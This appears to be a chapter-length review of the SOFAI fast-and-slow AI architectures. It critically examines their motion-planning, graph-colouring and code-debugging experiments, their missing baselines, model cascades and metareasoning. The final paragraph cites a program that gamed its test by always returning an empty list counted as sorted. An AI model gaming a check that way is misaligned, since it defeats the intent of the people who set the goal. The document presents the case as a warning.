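*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) applies the same pattern to steering a simulated robot from start to goal around rectangular obstacles, taking into account how the robot moves. The fast solver in the paper's system, Dual-MP, is a small neural network that chooses a control at each step based on the robot's recent positions, the nearby obstacles and the direction of the goal. A simple filter replaces any control that would cause a collision on the next step.

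The researchers tried two slow solvers. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly optimises the robot's path over a limited number of future steps. A control barrier function (CBF) needs less computation. It takes a control input that steers the robot towards the goal and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot away from obstacles.

Dual-MP first simulates the fast solver's whole trajectory and accepts it only if it reaches the goal without a collision. Otherwise, the slow solver plans a new trajectory if the module estimates that there is enough time for a problem of that difficulty. The table gives averages over six kinds of environment with 500 problems each. The quality score covers only successful trajectories and combines path length, smoothness and distance from obstacles into a number between 0 and 1.

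| Planner | Success | Mean time (seconds) | 90th percentile of time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast network alone | 36.4% | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| CBF alone | 82.0% | 0.66 | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| Dual-MP with CBF | 84.1% | 0.98 | 2.28 | 0.73 |
| MPC alone | 84.8% | 5.71 | 7.09 | 0.84 |
| Dual-MP with MPC | 85.1% | 4.98 | 8.09 | 0.78 |

With MPC as its slow planner, Dual-MP reduced the mean time by 13 per cent and kept the same success rate. About nine-tenths of the reduction came from the two most open environments, where the network often succeeded. In mazes and among walls with narrow gaps, MPC still did most of the planning. A failed fast attempt adds its own time to that of MPC, so the slowest cases became slower, which matters for a robot that has to respond by a deadline.

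Dual-MP with CBF was slower than CBF alone, even though the network solved about two-fifths of the problems. Those problems were mostly in environments where CBF was also quick. In the environment with a few large obstacles, the network averaged 112 milliseconds and CBF 121, so using the network could save almost no time. Yan and colleagues conclude that the value of arbitration depends mainly on how much the two solvers differ in running time. They consider the MPC version the best balance of success and speed, but CBF alone came within about three percentage points of that version's success rate in less than a seventh of the time.

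Quality fell with both slow solvers, whereas in classical planning the fast solver's plans were often shorter than LPG's. In both cases, the acceptance rule checks only whether an answer is valid, not whether the slow solver would have found a better one.

### Training the fast solver on slow solutions

Dual-MP also retrains its network as it works. The slow solver first solves 100 training problems, and the network learns to imitate its successful trajectories. SOFAI then works through the 500 test problems in blocks of 100. When the checker rejects a fast trajectory, the slow solver computes what the robot should have done at positions the network had reached. These corrections give the network examples of recovering from its own mistakes, which perfect demonstrations rarely contain. After each block, the researchers retrain the network on the original demonstrations and the new corrections.

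They then tested the network alone on 500 problems it had never trained on. The grid experiments lacked a similar test, with the slow solver removed and the obstacles changed. The networks that learned from CBF improved from 36.3 to 49.5 per cent success, and those that learned from MPC from 25.8 to 30.3 per cent. Experience with the slow solver therefore carries over to new layouts, at least within the same kind of environment.

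Although MPC was the better slow solver, the network learned better from CBF. Yan and colleagues explain that MPC's trajectories often depend on choosing a route far ahead, which a network with only local information can't reproduce. CBF makes short, local corrections that are easier to imitate. Among walls with narrow gaps, the network's success rate rose from 11.2 to 30.4 per cent with CBF as the teacher but fell from 12.6 to 4.4 per cent with MPC.

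The researchers also tried starting MPC from the network's rejected trajectory. This did not consistently save time, and in environments with dead-end traps it reduced successful MPC runs from 331 to 311, apparently because MPC began its search in the same poor region where the network had failed. They considered using the network's confidence to choose which rejected trajectories to reuse, but dropped the idea because confidence did not predict feasibility reliably enough.

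## Constraint satisfaction and code debugging with language models

When the validator rejects a plan in Plan-SOFAI, the fast solver gets no information about the error. In SOFAI-v2 (2024) and SOFAI-LM (2025), the fast solver is a general-purpose language model that receives the checker's findings and tries again. The module calls the slow solver only when these attempts fail.

### A five-node example

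A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and rules about which combinations are allowed. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any rule, so the rules are hard constraints, unlike the penalties in the grid. In graph colouring, the variables are the nodes of a network, the values are colours, and the rules forbid connected nodes from having the same colour.

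Suppose the fast solver has three colours for five nodes, A to E, with connections (edges) A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E. It first makes A red, B green, C blue, D blue and E red. Four of the five edges are fine, but C and D are both blue. The checker tests each edge and reports the clash at C–D. On its second attempt, the fast solver makes D green, and the colouring is valid.

The checker identifies the broken edge but not how to fix it, and most of the obvious fixes fail here. Making D red would create a new clash with E. C can't be recoloured on its own, because its neighbours already use all three colours. In larger graphs, one correction can require a long series of others.

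The slow solver in SOFAI-v2 is DSATUR, a colouring algorithm from 1979, with backtracking added. At each step, it colours the node whose neighbours already have the most different colours, and it breaks ties by choosing the node with the most edges. In the example, it starts with C, then colours A, B, D and E without a clash. If only two colours were available, it would have none left for B, so it would undo its earlier choices, try the alternatives and eventually establish that no colouring exists, because A, B and C are all connected to each other and need three colours.

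### What SOFAI-v2 changes

In *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring*, Khandelwal, Pallagani, Srivastava and Rossi describe a loop with these steps:

1. The module searches its episodic memory, a store of past problems and SOFAI's solutions to them, and adds similar cases to the prompt.
2. The language model proposes a colouring. In the experiments that include unsolvable graphs, it may also answer "NOT SOLVABLE".
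3. A checker looks for clashes and uncoloured nodes, and the module gives the answer a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the module accepts the answer.
4. Otherwise, the module lists the errors or supplies a small worked example, which it makes by taking part of the graph and colouring it with a simple method. The language model then tries again.
5. After five failed attempts, or sooner if the scores stop improving, the module calls DSATUR.

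The researchers call the score in step 3 "confidence", but the module assigns it. In the grid and the first planning version, the fast solver supplied its own confidence score.

The published details suggest two weaknesses in the memory. Each stored case includes the graph's chromatic number, the smallest number of colours that will do. If the module compares this number when it looks for similar cases, it needs the new graph's chromatic number too, which would already settle whether the graph can be coloured with the colours allowed. A remembered case can also mislead. One of the printed prompts asks for a colouring of the five-node graph above with two colours, which is impossible because A, B and C form a triangle, but the example it includes from memory is a triangle coloured with three.

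### Where the gains of SOFAI-v2 come from

The fast solver in the experiments was Mistral-7B, a small open language model. The researchers generated random graphs with 5 to 50 nodes and, in the main tests, included each possible edge with a probability of 50 per cent. They compared SOFAI-v2 with each of its solvers and with the first version of SOFAI, which takes one answer from the language model and calls DSATUR if that answer isn't good enough. The table gives success rates as rounded percentages.

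| Graphs | Mistral-7B alone | DSATUR alone | First version | SOFAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, 5 nodes | 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Solvable, 15 nodes | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Solvable, 20 nodes | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Solvable, 30 to 50 nodes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsolvable, 15 nodes | 38 | 77 | 90 | 94 |
| Unsolvable, 20 nodes | 46 | 4 | 48 | 76 |
| Unsolvable, 30 nodes | 54 | 0 | 63 | 73 |
| Unsolvable, 50 nodes | 4 | 0 | 4 | 54 |

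On solvable graphs, SOFAI-v2 did no better than DSATUR alone, except at 20 nodes, where its success rate was two percentage points higher. From 30 nodes up, the language model did not find a single valid colouring, even after five rounds of feedback. On the smallest graphs, with five nodes, feedback raised the model's success rate from about 20 per cent in the first round to nearly 80 per cent in the fifth, but DSATUR solves all of those graphs in a thousandth of a second.

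The large gains are all on unsolvable graphs, where the correct answer is "NOT SOLVABLE". A checker can't confirm this answer by looking at the edges, because there is no colouring to check. Confirming it would take a proof, and DSATUR did not complete one for any graph of 30 nodes or more. SOFAI-v2's successes there must be cases in which the language model answered "NOT SOLVABLE" and the module accepted the answer without proof.

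A program that always answered "NOT SOLVABLE" would score 100 per cent on these unsolvable graphs. On mixed sets, half solvable and half not, it would score about 50 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for SOFAI-v2 at 20 nodes and 28 per cent at 50. The researchers credit the module with recognising unsolvable problems. Repetition could produce much of the same effect, because every colouring of an unsolvable graph fails, and after each failure the model can answer "NOT SOLVABLE" instead. A model that gave that answer at random half the time would give it within five attempts in 97 per cent of cases. To judge whether SOFAI-v2 recognises unsolvable problems, we would need to know how often it also gave that answer for solvable graphs, which the results do not report separately.

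Some of the larger graphs labelled "unsolvable" may have a solution. The researchers calculated the chromatic numbers with DSATUR, which could not finish graphs of this size within its 200-second limit in the experiments. They may have let it run longer when labelling the graphs. If they used it without backtracking, it could have overestimated the number of colours a graph needs.

According to the abstract, SOFAI-v2 has a 17 per cent higher success rate than symbolic solvers and takes 32 per cent less time. The times are hard to interpret. On solvable five-node graphs, SOFAI-v2 averaged 0.92 seconds, but Mistral-7B alone took 3.23 seconds for a single pass, and SOFAI-v2 starts with that same pass. On solvable 30-node graphs, every system failed every time, and DSATUR used its full 200 seconds. SOFAI-v2 averaged only 117 seconds on these graphs, although it is supposed to call DSATUR after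 the language model fails.

This version of DSATUR is also a weak baseline. According to Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, the graphs that are hard for exact colouring programs usually have hundreds or thousands of nodes. If a solver needs 70 seconds for 15 nodes, the cause is probably its implementation. It may, for example, be searching for the smallest number of colours when it only has to check whether a given number is enough.

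### Does the model use the feedback?

SOFAI-v2 is based on the idea that a language model colours graphs better when told which edges clash. Stechly and colleagues had tested this a year earlier with GPT-4, using 100 graphs of 10 to 17 nodes and up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 alone coloured 16 per cent correctly. With an exact checker, it coloured nearly 40 per cent correctly. It made no significant difference whether the checker listed all the clashes, named only the first, or just reported that the answer was wrong.

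They then dropped the feedback, took 15 separate answers from GPT-4 and let the checker pick out a correct one if there was one. This also solved 40 per cent of the graphs. The gain therefore came from having more attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. If each attempt had an independent 16 per cent chance of being correct, 93 per cent of the graphs would have had a correct answer among the 15. The actual figure was lower because some graphs were evidently much harder for GPT-4 than others, and repeated attempts helped little with those.

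*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the study to planning and a number puzzle. Simply re-prompting the model and testing its answers with a sound checker again kept most of the benefit of the more elaborate set-ups.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may make better use of corrections. Testing this would require a control in which the language model receives only "try again" as feedback, and neither SOFAI paper reports one. SOFAI-LM's tests of feedback compare two layouts of the same information. Without that control, the loop's gains are evidence that repeated attempts with a checker help, but only weak evidence that the specific feedback does.

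### How SOFAI-LM works

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the symbolic solver with a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The fast solver gets up to 15 attempts, with feedback after each failure. If none is correct, or if progress stalls, the reasoning model takes over and its answer is final.

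Neither model needs extra training, so a designer can swap models freely. Each kind of task, however, needs a new checker and a new form of feedback. SOFAI-LM stores anything it learns in its memory and prompts, whereas Yan and colleagues retrain their fast motion planner on the slow solver's corrections.

The arbitration rule is much simpler than those in the grid and planning versions. An answer passes only if it is completely correct, and the module counts rounds and checks for progress. The published procedure does not include risk aversion, an estimate of the resources the slow solver would need, or a record of its past performance.

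The main experiments used Granite 3.3 8B, an IBM model, with its reasoning mode switched off as the fast solver, and DeepSeek R1 8B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1, as the slow one. Other runs used Llama 3.1 8B as the fast solver, and Qwen 3 8B or Granite in its reasoning mode as the slow one. Each of these models has about eight billion parameters (the "8B" in its name), which is small enough to run on a good desktop computer.

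For colouring, the researchers generated 100 graphs of each size, from 5 to 25 nodes. For debugging, they used the Python and C++ parts of DebugBench, a collection of 4,253 short programs, each with a deliberately inserted bug. LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, checks each repaired program by running it on hidden test cases. If the program fails, the site returns the share of tests passed and one failing case.

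One of these programs is supposed to return the k-th smallest factor of a number n. In the published walk-through, Granite's first repair fails for n = 4 and k = 3. The factors of 4 are 1, 2 and 4, so the answer should be 4, but the program returns −1. The module sends Granite this input with the expected and actual outputs, and the second repair passes every test.

A second walk-through, of a ten-node graph with four colours, shows how repairs can go wrong. The first colouring has clashes among nodes h, i and j. The module lists them and adds a correct colouring of those three nodes alone. In one version of the example, the model adopts that colouring but also changes other nodes, creating a new clash between a and c. The printed feedback also omits a fourth clash, between f and i. Such an omission might waste a round but would not make the module accept a wrong answer, because it accepts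 a colouring only when every edge passes.

### Results and what to pass to the slow solver

The table shows success rates for the main pair of models.

| Task | DeepSeek R1 8B alone | SOFAI-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 25 nodes | 2% | 42% |
| Debugging, Python | 37% | 70% |
| Debugging, C++ | 40% | 73% |

The colouring figures appear to cover only solvable graphs. If so, the gain can't come from unproven claims that a graph has no solution, as SOFAI-v2's gain did.

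In graph colouring, the reasoning model contributed almost nothing to SOFAI-LM's score. With the settings used, it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so it would solve the same 2 per cent of graphs within SOFAI-LM as it does alone. Granite and the checker must therefore account for at least 40 of the 42 percentage points.

The biggest improvement came in the first five rounds, with smaller ones up to the fifteenth. In Brodsky's article, Rossi says that "looping once or twice is often enough" for high-quality answers. That may be true of easy problems, but more than half of the 25-node graphs were still unsolved after 15 rounds.

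Khandelwal and colleagues also varied the form of the feedback on these graphs. Listing each error on a separate line worked better than putting the same information on one line. Storing only the solved problem in memory worked better than including all the failed attempts. The best combination reached 42 per cent in an average of 27 seconds. For debugging, they nevertheless chose single-line feedback, citing the same analysis.

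When the fast solver has used up its attempts, the module can give the reasoning model the problem alone, the problem with one earlier attempt, or the problem with the full history of attempts and feedback. In colouring, the problem alone worked best with every pair of models. In debugging, including earlier attempts raised the success rate, and the full history did best in the additional model pairs. Using the full history usually took more time, though with Qwen it slightly reduced the average time for C++.

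The researchers suggest that the difference lies in the kind of repair. A bug in DebugBench affects one part of the program, so a nearly correct attempt is a good place to start, while a bad colouring may have to be redone from scratch. The kind of feedback could explain the difference equally well. A failed test gives the reasoning model new information about what the program should return for a particular input, whereas the model could already work out a list of clashing edges from the graph and the colouring. With only two tasks, the experiments can't separate these explanations. A task with local repairs but uninformative feedback, such as debugging with the test inputs and outputs removed from the history, would help.

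### Can the pair outperform reasoning models?

For the models tested, the claim in the title holds in the sense that a small language model with up to 15 checked attempts, backed by a small reasoning model, beats one unchecked attempt by that reasoning model. The result was similar with every pairing. The most informative pairing uses Granite for both solvers, because they then differ only in whether the reasoning mode is on. In debugging, SOFAI-LM more than doubled the success rate of Granite's reasoning mode.

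But the checker could help the reasoning model too. Both tasks come with one, so a user could test the model's answer and ask again if it is wrong. Checked attempts raised GPT-4's result from 16 to 40 per cent, but the published comparison doesn't include a run of DeepSeek R1 8B with the checker. Without that run, we can't tell whether SOFAI-LM does better because of its division of labour or because only SOFAI-LM has the checker.

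The best defence of the comparison is that giving the reasoning model a single attempt is fair if one pass takes as long as the whole loop. The researchers give conflicting accounts of the timing. When discussing the loop by itself, they call the reasoning model "faster on average" but then write that the loop solves more problems "while using much less time". In the final comparison, they report that SOFAI-LM is faster on both tasks, especially colouring.

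SOFAI-LM can't save very much time on graph colouring if it works as described. It failed on 58 per cent of the 25-node graphs, and each failure should have included a full call to the reasoning model. Its average time would then be at least about 58 per cent of the reasoning model's, before counting the fast attempts. The average could be lower if the reasoning model were much quicker on the graphs that Granite fails to solve, but that is unlikely because Granite fails on almost all graphs.

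The temperature setting may have put the reasoning model at a further disadvantage. Khandelwal and colleagues ran all models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next word. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) report in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* that DeepSeek recommends at least 0.5 for R1. This advice is for the full model, but it may also apply to the small one, which learned from the full model's output.

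Larger reasoning models were already much better at small colouring problems in early 2025. Heyman and Zylberberg gave several of them 500 graphs with eight nodes and four colours, five times each. OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, both at their highest effort setting, made no errors in 2,500 attempts when the prompt presented the task as mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10 per cent of the solvable graphs. Performance depended heavily on the model and on how long it reasoned, and o3-mini's error rate fell steeply as its effort setting rose. SOFAI-LM's hardest graphs have 25 nodes, so these results do not settle how such models would do on them.

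Khandelwal's web page lists *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* as under review at the ICML 2026 conference. No one appears to have repeated its SOFAI-LM experiments independently or run them with models released in 2026, so the gap of 42 to 2 per cent is not a reliable estimate for current reasoning models. A strong reasoning model would probably shrink or close the gap, because a score of 2 per cent leaves so much room for improvement. It would also make the slow solver worth calling.

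A good exact program should easily colour a graph with 25 nodes, so neither language model is the sensible choice for that task. SOFAI-LM is more interesting for tasks like debugging, which have a checker but no conventional program that solves them.

### Why a checker is a better trigger than confidence

A confidence score predicts whether an answer is right, while a checker tests the answer itself. A colouring is correct only if it has no clashes, so the module can accept or reject it regardless of how confident the model was or which solver produced it.

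In 2023, Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 without the exact checker, letting it judge its own colourings and produce its own feedback. At some point it generated a correct colouring for 40 of the 100 graphs, about as many as with the checker. But it did not recognise any of them as correct, usually because it reported clashes between unconnected nodes, and it kept revising until it had replaced nearly all of them with wrong answers. The final success rate was 1 per cent. The same model generated the colourings in both set-ups, so the difference came from whether the process stopped at a correct one. In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings.

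Reasoning models can make the same kind of mistake. Heyman and Zylberberg found that most of these models' errors came from calling a solvable graph unsolvable, often after adding an edge that was not in the prompt. For DeepSeek R1, 33 of the 39 such answers in the mathematical version would have been correct if the added edges had existed. These errors are a particular problem for SOFAI because its checker can test every graph-colouring answer except "NOT SOLVABLE". A cautious module would accept that answer from a language model only with a proof from an exact solver.

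The checker's second advantage is that it can often locate the error. In graph colouring, it identifies the edge whose endpoints share a colour, while in debugging it gives an input on which the program fails, which narrows the search but does not identify the faulty line. Passing every test is also weaker evidence of a correct solution than finding no clashes in a colouring, because the program can still fail on an untested input.

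The share of edges satisfied or tests passed is less useful as a measure of progress. With four colours, even a random colouring satisfies three-quarters of the edges on average, and a colouring with a single clash may need changes almost everywhere. SOFAI-v2's rule for an improving trend requires the score to rise in every round, so it could stop a language model that has to accept more clashes temporarily to reach a solution.

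A checker also applies only the rules its programmer wrote into it. The correctness formula printed for SOFAI-LM counts clashing edges but not colours, so taken literally it would give full marks to an answer that uses a different colour for every node, although the prompt allows only four. The program may well enforce the limit when it reads the answer. In graph colouring, the omission would be easy to notice and correct because the complete list of rules fits in two sentences, which is rarely possible for ethical rules.

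Finally, the checker can detect that the fast answer is wrong, but it cannot predict whether the slow solver will do better. On 25-node graphs, SOFAI-LM should have called DeepSeek R1 8B for more than half of the problems, and those calls could have added at most two correct colourings per hundred graphs. The grid and planning versions used past cases to estimate the benefit of a slow call or the time it would take. With a similar record and the checker's results, the module could stop making slow calls after a few dozen failures and use the time for more fast attempts, or report that it has no solution.

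## Whether a separate arbitration module is needed

SOFAI's researchers put the choice between solvers in a separate module mainly to make the system easier to control. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, they argue that language models are hard to govern because of their size, the data and computing power they need, and the decisions people still make for them, such as how to prompt them. A separate module can evaluate an answer without information about how the solver produced it. A designer can also read the module's rule and change a threshold, whereas in a reasoning model the tendency to think for longer is spread across billions of trained weights.

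The researchers also value being able to swap solvers, and SOFAI has worked with several fast and slow ones. But in the grid, a new solver needs its own record of broken constraints. If a designer installed a better fast solver and kept the old one's record, the module would still rate the new solver as unreliable.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues contrast SOFAI with earlier dual-process systems whose switching is hard-coded or does not adapt, and call SOFAI's switching mechanism "learnable". However, only the averages and the reflection term change with experience, while the rule and its thresholds stay as the designer set them.

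These are good reasons to keep some control outside the solvers, but simpler kinds of outside control would have most of the same advantages.

### Choosing before any solver has run

Algorithm selection uses a problem's features, such as its size, to predict which program will solve it best, and then runs that program. SOFAI's module chooses later, after the fast solver has produced an answer.

In the grid, the fast solver's answer gives the module little extra information if that solver makes no random moves, because its move then follows from the current cell and the stored records. The answer is more informative when the fast solver sometimes moves at random, since the module can then catch a bad move. In the *Communications of the ACM* version, the estimated gain does not depend on the proposed move.

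In planning, the module checks whether the fast solver's plan works, which no feature of the problem can guarantee. The published results allow a rough estimate of how much this check helps. The table uses the averages for each domain to compare SOFAI with a hypothetical selector that runs Fast Downward on Ferry, Gripper, Miconic and the Tower of Hanoi, and Plansformer on Blocksworld and Briefcaseworld.

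| Arrangement | Valid plans | Shortest possible plans | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner per domain, chosen in advance | 81.8% | 80.2% | 0.90 |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward in all six domains | 84.3% | 81.0% | 8.72 |
| Fast Downward in the four domains above, SOFAI in the other two | 84.3% | 82.2% | 7.42 |

Choosing a solver after seeing the fast answer yields 15 more valid plans out of 600, all in Blocksworld, where Fast Downward can solve some problems that Plansformer gets wrong. The selector takes about a tenth of the time. Its choices rely on hindsight, but the domains differ so much that a few trial problems in each would probably lead to the same choices. The last row suggests that the two methods work best together. SOFAI already does some algorithm selection when it estimates from a problem's features whether the slow planner will finish in time, but only after the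 fast planner has run.

### Cascades and routers

A model cascade is closer to SOFAI. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes a cascade as trying language models in order, from cheap to expensive, until one gives an adequate response. A router sends the query straight to one model, so it is a form of algorithm selection. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of RouteLLM, which is trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers.

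Some systems choose a solver at each step of a solution, as SOFAI does at each move in the grid. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) calls a larger model only for steps where the smaller one's expected reward is low. The method assumes the larger model does at least as well on average at every step. SOFAI's grid rule keeps records for both solvers, so it can detect when the slow one does worse in a particular cell.

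SOFAI also estimates how long the slow solver will take, whereas the routing work described in *The Price of Thinking* treats each model's price per query as known. The estimate is useful because a search program such as Fast Downward may take a fraction of a second on one problem and run out of time on the next.

SOFAI-LM has neither of these features. Its arbitration is essentially a two-model cascade with a checker, in which the faster model gets up to 15 attempts.

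### Models that set their own effort

Commercial systems make this choice in several ways. According to *Exstill* (2026), GPT-5 routes each request to a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. OpenAI's reasoning models also accept an effort setting from "none" to "max", and Google's Gemini has a similar thinking level. The user or developer uses these settings to control roughly how much reasoning the model does, but the model determines when to stop.

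Researchers also train models to make the choice themselves. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) calls this "fundamentally a *routing* problem". The method compares how often a model solves a mathematics problem with short and with long reasoning, and uses the difference to train the model to choose a mode before it starts. With a threshold of 0.75, a small model used the short mode on 62 of 500 test problems, and overall accuracy was 83.8 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 increased that number to 155 and reduced accuracy to 82.2 per cent.

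The training signal resembles SOFAI's comparison of expected rewards. Unlike SOFAI, the model encodes past cases in its weights, so a designer can change the threshold but cannot look up the cases behind a particular choice.

A model that controls its own effort has the advantage of being able to continue from its unfinished reasoning, while SOFAI's slow solver usually starts over. But when the model checks its own work, it may repeat its mistake, which a separate checker might catch.

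### The value of computation

SOFAI's comparison of gain and cost belongs to an older theory called rational metareasoning, which treats thinking as an action with costs and benefits. Russell and Wefald set it out in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). The value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ U(a | c)] − maxₐ U(a) − cost(c).

Here U(a) is the expected usefulness of action a given current information, and U(a | c) is the revised estimate after the computation. E averages over the computation's possible results. The computation is worth doing if the total is positive.

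Suppose one move has an expected reward of −60. Another is equally likely to bring −40 or −100, for an average of −70. Without further computation, the first move is better. A computation that reveals the second move's reward would lead to a switch half the time, raising the average result to −50. The computation is therefore worth 10 points minus the penalty for running it.

SOFAI's grid rule approximates the first term with the slow solver's average past reward and the second with the average for the proposed fast move. Its cost is the share of the remaining time that the slow solver is likely to use. This simplifies the theory in three ways:

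- The formula assumes that the agent takes the better option after thinking, so the information cannot lower the expected reward before costs. In the grid, the slow solver's move replaces the fast one even if its record is worse.
- An average of past rewards does not show what the slow solver might discover this time.
- Russell and Wefald applied the idea to single steps of a search, which can stop when another step is no longer worthwhile. SOFAI decides once and lets the slow solver finish.

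Calculating the exact value of running a computation can take longer than running it, so some simplification is unavoidable. SOFAI's quick first check addresses this problem.

The 2021 paper on metacognition cites a neuroscience theory as the human parallel for its test of gain against cost. In *The Expected Value of Control* (2013), Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen propose that a brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, weighs the expected payoff of mental control against the effort, and selects both what to control and how strongly. SOFAI can only call the slow solver or not, so the graded effort settings of reasoning models are closer to the theory's idea that control varies in strength.

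A reliable checker simplifies the calculation. If all correct answers are equally good, any computation after finding one is wasted. After a wrong answer, calling the slow solver is worthwhile if its chance of success multiplied by the value of a solution exceeds the value of the computation it uses. On SOFAI-LM's 25-node graphs, at most 2 of about 60 slow calls could have succeeded, so a correct colouring would have to be worth about 30 times as much as the computation for one call.

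### The missing comparisons

The SOFAI papers mostly compare the combined system with its own solvers, and sometimes with other versions of SOFAI. The experiments on grids, planning, colouring and debugging omit three baselines that would test the arbitration itself: a tuned fixed threshold, a random mix with the same share of slow calls, and a learned router.

A tuned threshold would call the slow solver whenever one number, such as the fast solver's confidence, fell below a fixed value. Researchers would choose that value on separate problems, then compare the threshold with SOFAI at equal running time. If the threshold did as well, SOFAI's records, resource estimates and reflection would add nothing to performance on that task.

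The grid's ablation tables contain a partial test of this kind. They compare adding reflection at a tolerance of 0.95 with leaving reflection out and raising the tolerance to 1. Reflection gave the higher reward in six of the ten combinations of fast solver and grid type, and the higher tolerance did in the other four. The higher tolerance took less time in all ten. With three constrained directions and 25 per cent random fast moves, for example, reflection scored −94.00 in 37 milliseconds, and the higher tolerance scored −95.99 in 27. Raising the tolerance, a single fixed number, therefore achieved most of what reflection did.

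Comparing SOFAI with a random mix of its two solvers would test whether the module calls the slow solver at the right moments. In the main grid experiment, the slow solver made 34 per cent of the moves. If SOFAI had picked one solver at random for each trajectory, choosing the slow one 34 per cent of the time, and each solver had performed as it did alone, the average reward would have been about −369. SOFAI's actual average was much higher, at −121.50.

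Choosing a solver at random for each move would be a harder test. Slow moves would still break the fast solver's loops and add good examples to the shared records. If this random mix also scored about −120, SOFAI's advantage would come from combining the solvers and sharing their experience, and the module's choice of when to use each solver would contribute little.

A learned router would train on past problems to predict when calling the slow solver helps. Comparing it with SOFAI's hand-written rule would show how much the rule could be improved, and testing it on new grids or planning domains would show whether its predictions carry over. The SOFAI-v2 and SOFAI-LM papers both list learned policies as future work.

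Comparisons should also allow each system the same number of attempts. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* counts a problem as solved by a system if any of three runs succeeds, and reports the shortest of the three times. SOFAI-v2 can make five attempts in each run, or 15 in total, while the language model alone has three.

### Outside control compared with the model's own

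Independent studies from 2026 have compared outside control with simpler ways of using a single model. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested a controller that uses a model's first attempt to decide whether the model should check and repair its answer. The controller has no access to the correct answer, so it uses signals such as the attempt's length and whether the model reached its length limit. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on 500 mathematics problems.

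| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| Always check the answer | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| Controller decides | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| One attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |

The token averages include the prompt and any extra call needed to extract a final answer. The controller turned correct answers into wrong ones less often than constant checking, in 1.0 per cent of all answers compared with 2.2 per cent. But giving the model a longer initial limit achieved about the same accuracy with 28 per cent fewer tokens. Many failures under the short limit were unfinished attempts. Dip and colleagues therefore advise tuning the initial limit before adding a controller.

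A simple statistical formula using such signals reached 75.9 per cent, close to the 76.3 per cent of a controller based on a trained language model, so a learned router for SOFAI might not need to be elaborate either.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, made a more direct comparison across eight current models and four benchmarks in mathematics, science and software. Having the model read the task and choose its own effort level had no consistent advantage over choosing levels at random. In another arrangement, called laddering, the model started at its lowest level and tried again at its highest if an external test rejected its answer.

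For every model and benchmark, laddering solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line, it raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent and cut the cost by 17.4 per cent. But it cost more for four of the eight models on that benchmark.

This supports SOFAI's practice of trying the fast solver first and keeping an answer that passes the checker. More effort did not always help. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at its "high" setting and 73 at the next level up. Each task ran only once per level, so some of these reversals are due to chance. Laddering also benefits from a second attempt, and giving the highest level two checked attempts would show how much of the gain comes from the extra attempt.

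Outside control can improve results only if the option that uses less compute sometimes fails. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of escalation with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models solved all eight tasks at low effort, so the test could not show whether outside control helps.

The result for self-chosen effort is also narrow, because the models in the study by Sun and colleagues had to choose from the task description, before attempting the task. SOFAI's module chooses after evaluating an attempt, and a reasoning model can detect difficulties as it works. A fair test would give the model and an outside module the same first attempt and the same checker results, and let each decide whether to continue.

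## Experiments on ethical rules by the same researchers

Several of SOFAI's designers worked on ethical rules for AI before they turned to fast and slow thinking. In her slides for a September 2019 lecture in Milan, Rossi (2019) connects the two subjects. She describes one method that learns ethical constraints from examples and another that represents them explicitly. She then asks which is better, whether we should choose, and what happens in our brain, before moving on to fast and slow thinking.

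Ethics was not always a prominent aim of the project. The abstract of Booch and colleagues' 2020 paper lists adaptability, generalisability, common sense and causal reasoning as human abilities that AI lacks. The 2021 paper on metacognition adds ethical reasoning to a similar list. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also list ethical judgement, but it is not among the three abilities they test. The work on ethical rules is in separate papers, which use other methods to choose between a goal and a rule.

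### Preferences and ethical priorities

In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) distinguish preferences from ethical priorities. Preferences are a person's own tastes, such as wanting to drive home quickly. Ethical priorities come from moral values, laws or social norms, such as a speed limit, and they rank above preferences. Rossi and Mattei want AI systems to find their own way to a goal within boundaries set by these priorities. Without boundaries, a system can meet its goal in ways nobody wanted. For example, one sorting program always returned an empty list because the test counted an empty list as sorted.

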